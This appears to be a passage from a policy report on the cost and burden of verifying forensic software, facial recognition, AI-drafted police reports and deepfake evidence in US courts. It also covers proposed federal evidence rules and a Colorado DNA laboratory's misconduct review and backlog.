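| A working copy of the program | How results change with different inputs and settings | Why the program gave a particular result |
| Source code that the expert can only read | Mistakes in individual parts | Which parts handled the client's data |
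| Source code that the expert can run step by step | What the program did with the client's data | Whether the laboratory's measurements were right |

The New Jersey Appellate Division's opinion in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) describes the terms on which Cybergenetics first offered to show its code. The company would choose the time and place, supervise the expert and record everything on video. The expert could take notes only by hand and had to give them to the company afterwards. A breach would bring an automatic fine of $1 million. Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, objected that he could not run the code or email specialists in other fields, and he doubted that any expert would accept the liability. The company later let experts keep their notes but left most of the other terms in place.

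In a declaration opposing disclosure, Perlin, who was also the state's expert witness, told the court that TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. He estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to review them all. That is 17,000 hours, which would cost $3.4 million at a hypothetical $200 an hour. The estimate served his company's interest in keeping a trade secret, since a court might see little point in ordering a review that nobody could finish.

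The arithmetic is correct, but an expert would rarely review code that way. Matthews, a computer scientist who has examined TrueAllele for the defence, explains in *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (2022) that reviewers use search tools to jump between related parts of a program and run it step by step to see which parts handle the data in question. Experts can do neither with only a screen and a pen, so the company's terms, which limited them to these, would have pushed the work closer to Perlin's estimate.

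The New Jersey Appellate Division ruled for Pickett in February 2021, 22 months after Perlin testified. The ruling lets defendants see the source code under a protective order if they show a "particularized need" for it. Judges should consider how specific the request is, how far expert testimony supports it, and how to protect the company's secrets. The defence therefore needs an expert's help to get the code before an expert can examine it.

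Defense experts who win access to source code may still be unable to check it properly. Matthews took part in *United States v. Ellis*, the first federal case in which a judge ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code. The experts received two computers. One had a working program whose inner workings they could not see. The other had the source code, but some files were missing, and the rest were unsorted and came with no instructions for assembling them. The experts never got that code to run.

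### What code reviews have found

The strongest evidence for reviewing code comes from New York City, whose medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool and used it in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge gave the defence access to the code, Adams found errors in it and found that it did not follow the methods tested in the city's validation studies. The city stopped using the tool. In an earlier New Jersey case, outside reviewers found significant errors in the code of a police breathalyser.

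The New Jersey Appellate Division also wrote that analysts had found errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, after its developers had to reveal the code in 2015. The developers deny this in a public reply (STRmix, 2021). They say that they offer the code to defence teams under a confidentiality agreement and that outsiders had inspected it three times. Those reviews found none of the 14 errors discovered since the software's release, although some were in the code at the time.

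People found three of the 14 errors by noticing odd results and the other 11 by recalculating intermediate steps. The developers say none affected a conviction. In Queensland, Australia, one error led the laboratory to reissue 24 witness statements, all before trial and with at most minor changes to the ratio. According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), when the county prosecutors in Pickett's case asked the court to reconsider, they also argued that testing, not code review, had exposed the problems in both programs.

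The STRmix record suggests that reading code under restrictions is a poor way to find small numerical errors. But it doesn't show that testing the final output is enough, because most of the errors were found only when someone checked the intermediate steps. The experts in *Ellis* had asked to follow the program's internal operation on their client's data, which would have let them make similar checks.

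Other courts have often accepted that testing is enough. By 2021, Cybergenetics had counted 20 failed attempts by defence teams to get its source code, according to The Markup. In *Anderson*, Bove held that the government had shown TrueAllele to be reliable enough for a jury without disclosing the source code. The defence already had the algorithm, a computer running the program, about 27,000 DNA profiles and a log of changes to the code. The court also relied on 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin was an author of seven of those. Draft Rule 707, a proposed federal rule on machine output that a party offers without an expert, would probably not have changed the result, because Perlin testified. In New Jersey, a trial judge refused to exclude STRmix evidence from a criminal case (Lemieux, 2025).

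Perlin complains in Forensic Magazine that Anderson's lawyers tested nothing even though they had everything they needed. He asks why anyone would read source code for ten years when they could run the software on data. The complaint is partly fair, since tests on known mixtures can reveal false matches. But Matthews says that preparing a large set of profiles and automating hundreds of tests takes substantial engineering work. Even then, one client's data can trigger a fault that the test data did not. Free access to the program is therefore much less useful to a lawyer who cannot pay someone to test it.

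Much of this cost comes from checking the same program separately in each case. Suppose a thorough review costs $200,000 and prosecutors use the program in 2,000 cases. If one body paid for the review and shared the results, it would cost $100 per case, though it would need updating with each new version. A defendant who had to commission it alone would pay the full $200,000. Few experts seem to do this work, and the same people appear repeatedly. Anderson's experts before the trial judge, Brann, were Adams and Matthews.

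### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a "probe" photograph with a database and returns a list of people who look similar. In 2019 it led police to Francisco Arteaga after an armed robbery at a New Jersey phone shop. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that police had little other evidence and that Arteaga said he had never been to the state. Arteaga asked for 13 items, including the source code, error rates, any edits to the probe photo and the full list of candidates. A trial judge refused to make prosecutors disclose how the software worked, but a New Jersey appeals court reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga* (Mawla, 2023).

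Another New Jersey defendant, Tybear Miles, later asked for the same 13 items. An informant had given police the nickname and Instagram account of a man seen near a fatal shooting, and an officer ran the profile picture through facial recognition. One search ranked Miles eighth out of ten results, and a second returned five different pictures of him as the top five. No witness identified him as the gunman, and the state police could find no record of a search in his case.

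In June 2026, the state's highest court narrowed the earlier ruling with its decision in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Fasciale (2026), who wrote the opinion, had also written the *Pickett* decision. Prosecutors must disclose which software they used, who ran it, the photo they entered and the candidates it returned. Fasciale says that in most cases a fair trial will require at least this disclosure, even if prosecutors do not plan to mention the software at trial. To obtain source code or other trade secrets, the defence must show a particularised need.

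This division largely follows how much work checking takes. A lawyer can read a list of candidates in a few minutes and see that the software ranked seven others above the client, which might point to another suspect. The state's attorney general accepted that prosecutors should disclose basic facts like these, partly because they are much easier to produce. The police chiefs' association argued that disclosure of source code should be rare.

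The defence still has to pay for an expert before it can get proprietary material. Arteaga had an expert's detailed statement explaining why the defence needed the material. Miles had none, and his lawyer told the court, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case." The public defender's office gave the judges a copy of Arteaga's expert report, which shows how one office's work can help other defendants. But the court wanted evidence about the specific software used in Miles's case, so he may still need his own report.

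### Police reports that AI drafts

Police departments across the United States are also starting to use AI tools that draft incident reports from body-camera audio, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026). The officer is supposed to check the draft, and can do so more easily than anyone else because the officer was there. Any mistake that remains when the officer signs the report becomes part of the officer's own account.

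The defence can check an AI-drafted police report more easily if it can see the AI's original draft, because comparing the draft with the final version takes minutes. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Draft One, a leading product for writing these reports, did not keep the original draft. A defender could not tell whether a damaging phrase came from the officer's memory or from the software. A 2025 Utah law requires police reports to disclose any use of generative AI, and officers must certify that they have checked them. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, also requires police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of the footage used to create it.

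Checking the report against the recording takes far longer. Defenders often use police reports to decide which parts of the footage to watch, so if a report leaves something out, they may not watch the part that shows it. One defender told Cheong and colleagues about prosecutors handing over 12 hours of video, perhaps 10 of which had nothing to do with the crime. Watching it all would take most of the 13.8 hours that the 2023 standards allow for a minor misdemeanour.

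### Whether AI can help defenders

Cheong and colleagues at Princeton University interviewed 13 current or former public defenders and one investigator between March and August 2025. Twelve were eager to use AI to make sense of evidence, for instance by transcribing recordings or finding the moment when an officer reads a suspect their rights. Ten of the 14 had never used AI professionally. The sample was small and included five people from one federal office and six law professors, so the interviews are better evidence of defenders' reasons than of how common each view is.

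Cost was one barrier. A lawyer in Washington State who takes public defence cases without the backing of an office could not afford a standard legal research subscription. Another participant said that prosecutors had automated summaries of body-camera footage that defenders could not buy. All the participants worried about confidentiality, and some protective orders forbid defenders to put sensitive evidence into an AI system, even for simple transcription. Eight participants also found current tools unhelpful or unreliable.

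All the participants insisted that a person must verify what the AI produces. Checking a transcript can be quick, because the defender can search for a word and play the recording at that point. Confirming that the tool has missed nothing is much harder, because it means watching the whole recording. Several said they would still watch it all as a case progressed. One wanted a rule requiring human checks, because lawyers who are short of time would be tempted to trust the output.

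However, when researchers gave defenders software that predicts the sentence a client will receive, so few used it that the field experiment could not measure its effect on sentencing (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026, *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*). A reliable forecast could help a defender advise a client on whether to accept a plea offer. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the algorithm predicted sentences more accurately than they did.

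Abrams and colleagues used interviews and a prediction quiz to find out why lawyers resisted the tool. Lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the tool would help. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked facts they knew about the client, even though it predicted better than their intuition. Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also reduced trust. A lawyer cannot easily resolve doubts about accuracy in a single case, because the sentence may come months later and one result is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy. The researchers' test could settle that question for a whole office at once, but it was evidently not enough to change lawyers' habits.

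Prosecutors have a similar problem with the volume of digital evidence. The law professor Jenia Iontcheva Turner surveyed lawyers on both sides and found that they use AI cautiously, for tasks where they see little risk or can review the results, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026). Prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that helps the defendant. If a prosecutor relies on AI to find it and the AI misses something, an innocent person may be convicted. The defence cannot check the search if it receives only what prosecutors select. A defender who trusts AI too much can also fail a client, and may face professional discipline. Turner calls for stricter regulation and for public money to make reliable tools widely available.

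In *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* (2026), Princeton researchers Stammbach and Henderson describe a publicly funded search tool they built with New Jersey's public defender. It runs on the state's own computers and searches thousands of the office's appeal briefs and other documents. Because it returns work that defenders already know and trust, they have less to check than they would with a newly written answer. A New Jersey defender says the tool gives lawyers more time with clients, though the researchers don't report measuring the hours saved. The tool depends on a large office with a shared archive and a university partner. The Washington lawyer who could not afford a research subscription works alone, using the free database that comes with state bar membership.

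## Proposed US evidence rules on who must prove that AI output is reliable

Rules of evidence decide who has to prove what, so they also decide who pays for much of the checking. A defender who cannot afford a research subscription will rarely be able to hire a software expert, but would need one less often if prosecutors had to prove that their software was reliable before a jury heard its results. Since 2023, a committee that advises on the evidence rules for US federal courts has been studying how to handle both acknowledged AI output, such as a facial recognition match, and deepfakes, which are recordings or other items fabricated with AI and passed off as genuine.

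### Rule 702 and the way around it

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party offering expert testimony, called the proponent, to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The judge must find each of these more likely true than not.

Experts who rely on AI have to meet the same standard. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' (2026) agenda book for its May meeting describes two cases in which experts could not. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware, a damages expert used software that scored the importance of patents, but he could not explain how it calculated one of the scores. The judge excluded his testimony. In *Matter of Weber*, a trust dispute in a New York state court, an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot but could not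 remember what he had asked it. The court entered one prompt into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time.

An opponent can expose this kind of weakness cheaply by asking the expert how the tool works, but has nobody to ask if the proponent offers the output without an expert. The committee's chair, Furman (2026), explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when there is no expert. A proponent might file a certificate stating that a computer process produced the output, or call a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The proponent then has to show only that the evidence is authentic, which is a much lower standard than reliability. An opponent who suspects an error has to find it and pay for the search.

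If the government in *Anderson*, the Pennsylvania gun case, had called only a technician instead of TrueAllele's founder, it might have argued that Rule 702 did not apply.

### Two versions of draft Rule 707

The committee responded by proposing Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. Under the text reproduced in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if a human giving the same opinion would have to satisfy that rule. The proposal would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments".

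This version did not specify what kind of proof the proponent needed. In November 2025 the committee tentatively added a warning to the rule's official note that the requirements would be difficult and sometimes impossible to meet without an expert. But the rule itself still allowed a proponent to try without one. A prosecutor could have offered the vendor's existing validation studies at almost no cost. The defence would then have needed its own expert to find out whether those studies were relevant to the case.

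The May 2026 redraft is more demanding and covers only AI. It would ordinarily require the proponent to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. The proponent would also have to give the other side reasonable notice so that it has a fair chance to respond.

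Under the new note, the judge should consider whether the training data represented the population involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether someone can reproduce the output from the records the system keeps. The judge should also consider whether independent evaluators have tested the system, whether they and the opponent can get access to it, and whether the opponent has received the kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose. Corey Pickett's lawyers had to raise most of these questions themselves in New Jersey. Under the redraft, a proponent with poor answers might be unable to use the evidence, which gives prosecutors a reason to buy systems that outsiders can test.

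| Situation | What the proponent pays for | What the opponent pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules, with an expert | An expert who can defend the method | Questioning that expert, and perhaps hiring another |
| Current rules, without an expert | A certificate or a technician's time | Finding out how the system works and what went wrong |
| Draft Rule 707, August 2025 | Proof of reliability, possibly from existing studies | Testing that proof, probably with an expert |
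| Draft Rule 707, May 2026 | Notice and, ordinarily, an expert before trial | Questioning that expert, and perhaps hiring another for the trial |

Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to assess a facial recognition match: 30 to study the system and 10 to study the particular search. At $300 an hour, a defendant who hires the expert pays $12,000. A prosecutor's office that uses the same system in 100 cases pays for the study of the system only once, so it spends $309,000, or $3,090 per case. Prosecutors who now pay for none of this work would still spend more than they do today. But checking all 100 cases would cost about a quarter of what it would if each defendant's expert started from scratch.

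The redraft would still leave the defence with some costs. It requires an expert only for the judge's decision before trial, after which the proponent could show the jury the output without expert testimony. The note acknowledges that the opponent might find it harder to attack evidence that it cannot cross-examine, and suggests that judges warn jurors that machines make mistakes. The committee had a stricter draft that also required an expert at trial, but its members preferred this intermediate version.

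The burden would also fall on whoever offers the evidence, regardless of budget. A defender who wanted to use AI output to clear a client would ordinarily need an expert too. Rule 707 would cover only evidence that a party offers in court. When police use facial recognition just to find a suspect, as they did with Tybear Miles, the prosecution may never mention the search at trial. Federal rules also do not bind state courts, where most public defenders work, although many states model their own rules on them.

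### Objections to Rule 707

The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Furman calls the response mixed. In a February 2026 letter that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published, the Justice Department wrote that commenters overwhelmingly wanted more study and that civil litigators overwhelmingly opposed the text as drafted.

The department describes itself as the country's largest litigator, so it would often be the party paying for experts. It argued that the rule would raise costs and make trials more complex, and that there was little evidence of the problem the rule was meant to solve. It listed evidence that courts routinely accept without an expert, including security footage, toll records and phone contents extracted with a tool called Cellebrite. In civil cases, a person suing over an injury might have to prove that a hospital monitor is reliable,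 even though someone else owns it and its manufacturer is not involved in the case.

The hospital example is a good objection to the August text because "machine-generated" could describe almost any modern record. The redraft avoids much of this problem by covering only AI, but its definition of AI is broad enough to invite disputes about which systems it covers.

The department also argued that Rule 707 was redundant because Rule 702 already applies to evidence that requires an expert, and Rule 707 wouldn't apply to evidence that doesn't. That would be persuasive if judges always insisted on an expert where one was needed. Furman's committee proposed Rule 707 because it was not confident that Rule 702 would cover a technician reading out an AI result.

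There is little evidence that the rule is needed, but the rarity of reported cases only weakly suggests that there is no problem. Courts rule on this evidence only when someone objects, and the defendants least able to pay for an expert are the least likely to object. According to Furman, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association both told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts.

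Criminal defence lawyers disagreed about the rule. The federal defenders supported it, although the Justice Department thought that defenders who supported it had misunderstood how it would work. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) welcomed the committee's interest but asked it to pause before adopting the August text, to consider the effect on decisions about "life and liberty."

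Defence lawyers had reason to be wary of that text because it could have made AI evidence without an expert seem like a normal option. Prosecutors might then have replaced human analysts, whom a defender can question, with software that a defender must pay someone to examine. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) urged the committee to reject the rule and warned that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence.

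Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose suggestions influenced the drafting, answered this criticism in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, writing that "the status quo already allows this." She is right that the August text would have added a test where there may now be none. Nobody has data on whether it would also have tempted more prosecutors to do without experts. The redraft reduces that temptation, because a proponent who ordinarily has to pay for an expert before trial saves less by not using one at trial.

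Other commenters objected to the expert requirement itself. Some told the committee that unbiased validation tests could prove reliability just as well, and that future systems might validate themselves. Paying an expert to repeat the same explanation in every case would be wasteful for a widely used system with a strong independent test record. The redraft's exception for other proof could cover such a system, but only if judges found the circumstances exceptional.

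### Deepfakes: the opponent goes first

Draft Rule 901(c) would divide the burden of proof differently. Currently, a proponent needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that a recording is what the proponent says it is, and a witness who knows the events can usually provide that. Under the draft, an opponent who claims that someone fabricated the item with generative AI would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. Only then would the proponent have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

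According to the draft note, a bare accusation should not put the court and the proponent to the "time and expense" of proving a recording genuine. For ordinary recordings, the cost of examination supports this position. Suppose a forensic examination costs $2,000 and 5 of every 1,000 recordings are fake. Examining all 1,000 would cost $2 million, or $400,000 per fake found, even if the examiner missed none. Rule 707 covers a narrower group of evidence, all of it from systems that can make errors and that the proponent has chosen to rely on.

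But the first step could be expensive for an honest opponent. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter, has proposed that the note list eight kinds of supporting fact, such as inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file or gaps in the record of who held it. The commentator Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the item. For most of the others, the opponent needs the file and its history, which the proponent may hold, and often someone who can interpret them. A sworn denial from the person in the video might count as evidence, but it is unclear from the draft whether that would be enough.

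If the opponent clears the first step, the proponent's costs rise sharply. According to the draft note, a witness's word will not ordinarily be enough then, because a good fake can fool an honest witness. A tenant who filmed a leaking ceiling might need a forensic expert to defend the genuine video against a landlord who can afford to challenge it.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in a California state court, the judge had to check the evidence herself. Judge Victoria Kolakowski found that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video of a supposed witness. She also doubted other exhibits, but said that the court lacked the time, funding and expertise to examine them. She dismissed the case as a penalty for the fakes she had identified, so she never had to resolve those doubts. A judge who only suspected a fake could not have avoided the question this way.

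Draft Rule 901(c) would spare judges some of this work by making the parties produce the evidence. It would help less when neither side can pay for an examination, and it would do nothing about a fake that the opponent fails to notice.

Nobody knows how common deepfake evidence is. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges, and 15 of the 931 who replied had seen a party challenge a photo, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The response rate was 45%, and the survey would have missed any fakes that nobody challenged. One judge's answer led the committee to a Texas case in which prosecutors had obtained an indictment using fabricated audiovisual material from an informant. Brinsa notes that no one has established whether AI produced the material. The public record contains no sign that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication,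 which was revealed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction.

### The decisions of 2026

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to seek another round of comment on the revised Rule 707 yet. It also judged that the courts did not yet need a deepfake rule, but kept working on the draft so that it would be ready if that changed. Overley (2026) called the delay dramatic in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*. According to Brinsa, Furman thought getting the deepfake rule right was worth a year's wait.

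The committee wanted to hear first from technical experts and lawyers. Before the committee's autumn symposium, the business-oriented group Lawyers for Civil Justice proposed questions in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, including whether either rule was necessary and whether companies could work with them.

The committee met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the newest synthetic media from authentic material, and that making it takes little time or money. Brinsa treats these statements as a prediction, not proof, and notes that both speakers work on labelling systems that record where a file came from. If they are right, an opponent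 will find it harder to produce evidence of fabrication from the recording alone, which will raise the cost of meeting the first step of Rule 901(c) while fakes become cheaper to make.

Neither draft has become a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the rulemaking has stalled as lawyers and judges protest. Capra has suggested publishing the two rules together for comment. If that happened in August 2027 and the later stages took as long as they have for other recent amendments, the rules would not reach Congress until about spring 2029.

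### What remains if nothing changes

Without a new rule, Rule 702 still puts the burden of verification on the proponent when an expert relies on AI. *Jackson* suggests that judges can apply the rule to unfamiliar software without special instructions, and Capra sees no sign in the case law that they are struggling. An expert who cannot explain the tool risks exclusion, so the proponent has a reason to check before trial.

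When no expert testifies, the opponent has to act first, by objecting that the evidence requires specialised knowledge that a technician cannot supply. The Justice Department points out that courts routinely hear such objections. Making one costs much less than commissioning a code review. If the judge agrees, the proponent must find an expert or give up the evidence, which leaves both sides in roughly the position they would have had under the redraft.

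If the judge disagrees, the defence again has to look for its own expert. The objection also depends on the lawyer recognising that a result came from AI and needs an explanation. The redraft would have required the proponent to give notice that the result came from AI, at almost no cost. Courts could adopt a notice requirement without settling when an expert is necessary, and some commenters suggested drafting one with the committees responsible for civil and criminal procedure.

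## A crime laboratory that had to recheck its own work: Colorado

A rule can make prosecutors prove that their evidence is reliable, but someone qualified still has to check it. For DNA evidence, that person often works in a public crime laboratory. In 2023 the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI), a state agency that runs four such laboratories, found that one of its scientists had been manipulating DNA data. Although the errors came from a scientist, not AI, the case is good evidence about expert checking in general, because CBI had to review thousands of old results with the same small staff that tested new evidence.

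### Errors that routine review missed

At CBI, a second DNA scientist reviews each report, and then a manager does. Despite these reviews, Yvonne "Missy" Woods deleted and altered data for years. KUNC's *Colorado’s crime lab has been in crisis* reports that investigators heard she returned twice as many results as the next fastest scientist, and that some colleagues suspected her of cutting corners. Quality-control reports also flagged abnormalities in her work, but supervisors either did not follow up or accepted her explanation that stress and long hours had caused mistakes.

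An intern researching the scientific value of certain swabs finally exposed the problem, according to an internal affairs report by the Colorado Bureau of Investigation. The intern was looking at data from many past cases, which can reveal a pattern that a reviewer with one file would miss. By late September 2023, staff had found more than 30 cases since 2017 in which someone appeared to have deleted data.

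Woods pleaded guilty to perjury, forgery and two other charges, and in September 2026 a judge sentenced her to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors said she had manipulated and omitted data to speed up her work (Associated Press, *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data*, 2026). CBI's director has since acknowledged that the bureau missed the signs for years (Vaccarelli, *Colorado Bureau of Investigation director says department missed signs*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union alleges a cover-up (CBS News, *ACLU alleges years-long cover-up in Colorado DNA scandal*).

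### The price of looking back

The best evidence of the review's burden is a performance audit by the Colorado Office of the State Auditor, *Forensic Services Section DNA Evidence Testing* (2026). The auditors measured the laboratory's workload but did not examine the misconduct, because the criminal case was still open.

Woods had worked on about 10,800 cases in 29 years, and CBI decided to review them all. It moved most of its DNA scientists onto the review for the last two months of 2023, and they spent about half their time on it throughout 2024. They concluded that the misconduct had affected about 1,000 cases.

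If CBI had about 16 working DNA scientists during this period, as it did in February 2025, the review took roughly 10 years of one scientist's time. CBI expects a scientist to test 90 to 100 cases a year, so its scientists could have tested about 1,000 new cases instead. Checking an old case therefore took about a tenth as long as testing a new one, a review ratio of about 0.1. The review was still a heavy burden because CBI had to check 10,800 cases at once.

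People waiting for new results bore much of that burden. CBI measures turnaround time from the day police submit evidence to the day they receive the results. In sexual assault cases, reported turnaround rose from 275 days in November 2023 to 517 by January 2025, according to The Denver Gazette's *Colorado DNA scandal* (2025). Under a newer measure, the average fell from 450 days in June 2025 to 190 in January 2026.

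Staffing problems also contributed to the delays. CBI was already short of staff in 2021, two experienced scientists resigned in late 2022, and seven took extended leave during 2023. Turnaround in sexual assault cases had reached 263 days by mid-2023, before anyone had discovered the misconduct.

A 2025 state law sets a goal of 60 days for processing sexual assault kits, the sets of swabs that medical staff collect from victims. Laboratories must try to meet it "subject to available capacity, funding and personnel." That condition is realistic, but the law gives victims no remedy when a laboratory lacks capacity. CBI told the auditors that it did not expect to reach 60 days with its existing resources, and it set its own goal of 90 days.

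Prosecutors told the auditors that delays forced them to postpone cases or proceed without DNA evidence. Two survivors of sexual assault began raising money to pay for testing. Westword's *Colorado’s rape kit backlog is improving, but falling months behind schedule* reports that they had collected more than $122,000 by July 2026 and given nearly all of it to Denver's police laboratory. At the $2,000 per case that CBI was paying private laboratories, $122,000 would cover about 60 cases.

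### Where the $7.4 million went

In 2024 Colorado's legislature set aside about $7.4 million to deal with the misconduct. Of that, $4.4 million was to reimburse district attorneys for reviewing old convictions and retrying cases, and $3 million was for private laboratories to retest evidence. Hardly anyone requested a retest, and almost all of the $3 million went unspent.

CBI would retest a mishandled case if police or prosecutors asked, according to Westword's *Sex Assault Survivors Raising Money to Clear Major Rape Kit Backlog*. Defendants had the strongest reason to ask, but they apparently had to go through police or prosecutors, so the low demand does not show that they had no use for retesting.

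Defence lawyers also lacked information. A representative of the state public defender's office told lawmakers that CBI had not given the office what it needed to identify cases for further scrutiny, The Denver Gazette reports. CBI gave district attorneys the results of its case review only in September 2025, after a new law required it to. District attorneys then had until December to tell the affected defendants.

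By then the state had redirected the $3 million set aside for retesting, because in February 2025 the governor approved a plan to spend it on the backlog of sexual assault cases. That was a sensible use of unspent money, and many victims got answers sooner because of it. But prosecutors did not learn which cases might need retesting until about seven months after the plan was approved.

CBI expects fewer than half of the 1,000 affected cases to need retesting. Retesting 500 cases at the private laboratories' price would cost about $1 million, and the auditors warn that the original fund can no longer pay for it.

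None of the $7.4 million was for defence lawyers. The public defender's office and the state agency that pays private defence lawyers together represent more than 80% of Colorado's criminal defendants. They requested $2 million for the 2026 fiscal year to evaluate CBI's findings and appeal cases. The auditors recorded that request but no award, so it is unclear whether defenders received any money. Prosecutors, by contrast, had a fund for the same kind of work more than a year before CBI told them which cases to review.

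### Whether the laboratory caught up

CBI's backlog is the number of cases that police have submitted and CBI has not yet reported on, including those in progress. It fell from 2,448 DNA cases at the end of February 2025 to 1,459 at the end of December. The auditors' figures for the whole year suggest that contractors were responsible for most of the decline.

| DNA cases in 2025 | Received | Completed by contractors | Completed by CBI staff (the remainder) |
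|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault | 1,217 | 1,304 | 795 |
| Other | 1,125 | None listed | 1,552 |
| Total | 2,342 | 1,304 | 2,347 |

On these figures, CBI's own staff completed five more cases than police submitted, so they only kept pace with new work. They fell behind on sexual assault cases and caught up on others.

Even that may be too generous. The contractors did all their work after February. If CBI's staff had kept up with new submissions from then on, the backlog would have fallen by about 1,304 cases, but it fell by only 989. Some of the 315-case difference may be cases that contractors had finished but CBI had not yet reviewed. Any remainder would mean that the staff fell behind. The staff total also averages 130 cases for each of the 18 scientists working in the autumn, well above what CBI expected, so it may include some work done elsewhere.

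Outsourcing also created more checking. CBI took seven scientists off testing for most of 2025 to review the contractors' results and enter DNA profiles in the national database. FBI rules don't allow private laboratories to enter the profiles themselves. If the reassignment lasted ten months, the seven could have tested about 580 cases in that time. The contractors completed 1,304 cases, so the review ratio was about 0.45, although part of the scientists' effort was data entry. The state's net gain was about 720 cases. At $2,000 for each outsourced case, the state paid about $3,600 for each additional one.

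A laboratory that used AI to interpret DNA could face the same problem. CBI's scientists spend about half their time analysing results on computers and writing reports, so AI might save many hours. But a second scientist and a manager would still have to review each report, and staff told the auditors that managers already have a backlog of reviews. Drafting reports faster would add to that backlog.

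### Why a little extra work causes long waits

A simple model from queueing theory shows why experts who seem to have just enough time can have long queues. Suppose one scientist takes cases in the order they arrive. Utilisation is the share of the scientist's time that the work fills. The average wait before the scientist starts a case is:

average wait = utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × average time per case

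When utilisation rises from 85% to 95%, the workload grows by 12%, but the wait for a new case more than triples, from 5.7 to 19 times as long as it takes to test a case. This happens because cases arrive unevenly, and a busy scientist has few spare hours to catch up after a week when many arrive.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, that testing times vary widely around their average, and that nobody withdraws a case. It gives the long-run average wait, which exists only if utilisation stays below 100%. If every case took the same time, the wait would be half as long. Waits are also much shorter than the formula predicts when several scientists share one queue, because a single difficult case does not hold up all the others.

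The formula alone therefore cannot explain CBI's 500-day wait. Police submitted an average of 247 DNA cases a month in 2023. Even 17 scientists, the number CBI had in 2022, would finish only about 140 a month at the usual rate. Utilisation was above 100%, so the backlog would keep growing until police submitted fewer cases or the laboratory hired more people.

Dividing a backlog by the number of cases that staff complete each month gives the approximate wait. In February 2025, 16 scientists could finish about 133 cases a month, so the backlog of 2,448 cases would take about 18 months, or 560 days. CBI was then reporting that it finished 80% of its DNA cases within 527 days, although testing itself takes only four to six weeks. The two figures are close partly by luck, since CBI moves urgent cases to the front, but the comparison shows that the backlog can account for nearly all of the delay.

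High utilisation also slows recovery, because only spare capacity reduces a backlog. The last column of this table is for a hypothetical laboratory that can finish 200 cases a month and starts with 1,000 extra cases.

| Utilisation from new cases | Average wait for one scientist, in multiples of the time per case | Months to clear 1,000 extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 85% | 5.7 | 33 |
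| 95% | 19 | 100 |
| 99% | 99 | 500 |

A laboratory running at 95% of capacity could look efficient for years and then need more than eight years to recover from a review like Colorado's. The idle 15% at another laboratory lets staff recheck old work without making everyone else wait, though budget officials may see it as waste.

CBI expected to have 26 scientists working on cases in 2026, enough for 195 to 217 cases a month. The auditors estimated about 180 new submissions a month, which would use 83% to 92% of that capacity. But their total of 2,342 cases for 2025 averages 195 a month, which would leave no spare capacity at the lower estimate. Demand may also rise, because police pay nothing for CBI's tests and local laboratories expect them to send CBI more cases once the wait is shorter.

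### Two years to train a replacement

Hiring is slow to help because a new DNA scientist needs about two years of training to handle every stage of a case. Even an experienced recruit usually needs about a year, because scientists must qualify on CBI's own equipment. CBI has no dedicated trainers, so its experienced scientists have to teach as well as test. KUNC notes that newly trained scientists can often find better pay in the private sector. If they leave, another employer benefits from training the state paid for.

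Each time a scientist leaves, CBI therefore completes about 200 fewer cases before a replacement is ready. The auditors calculate that if a tenth of the planned 31 scientists left each year, trainees who could not yet work on cases would fill about six positions at any time. That would reduce testing capacity by 19%, not counting the trainers' time. If AI reduces the junior work through which people become experts, as Catalini and colleagues predict, other professions could face a similar delay when they try to train more checkers.

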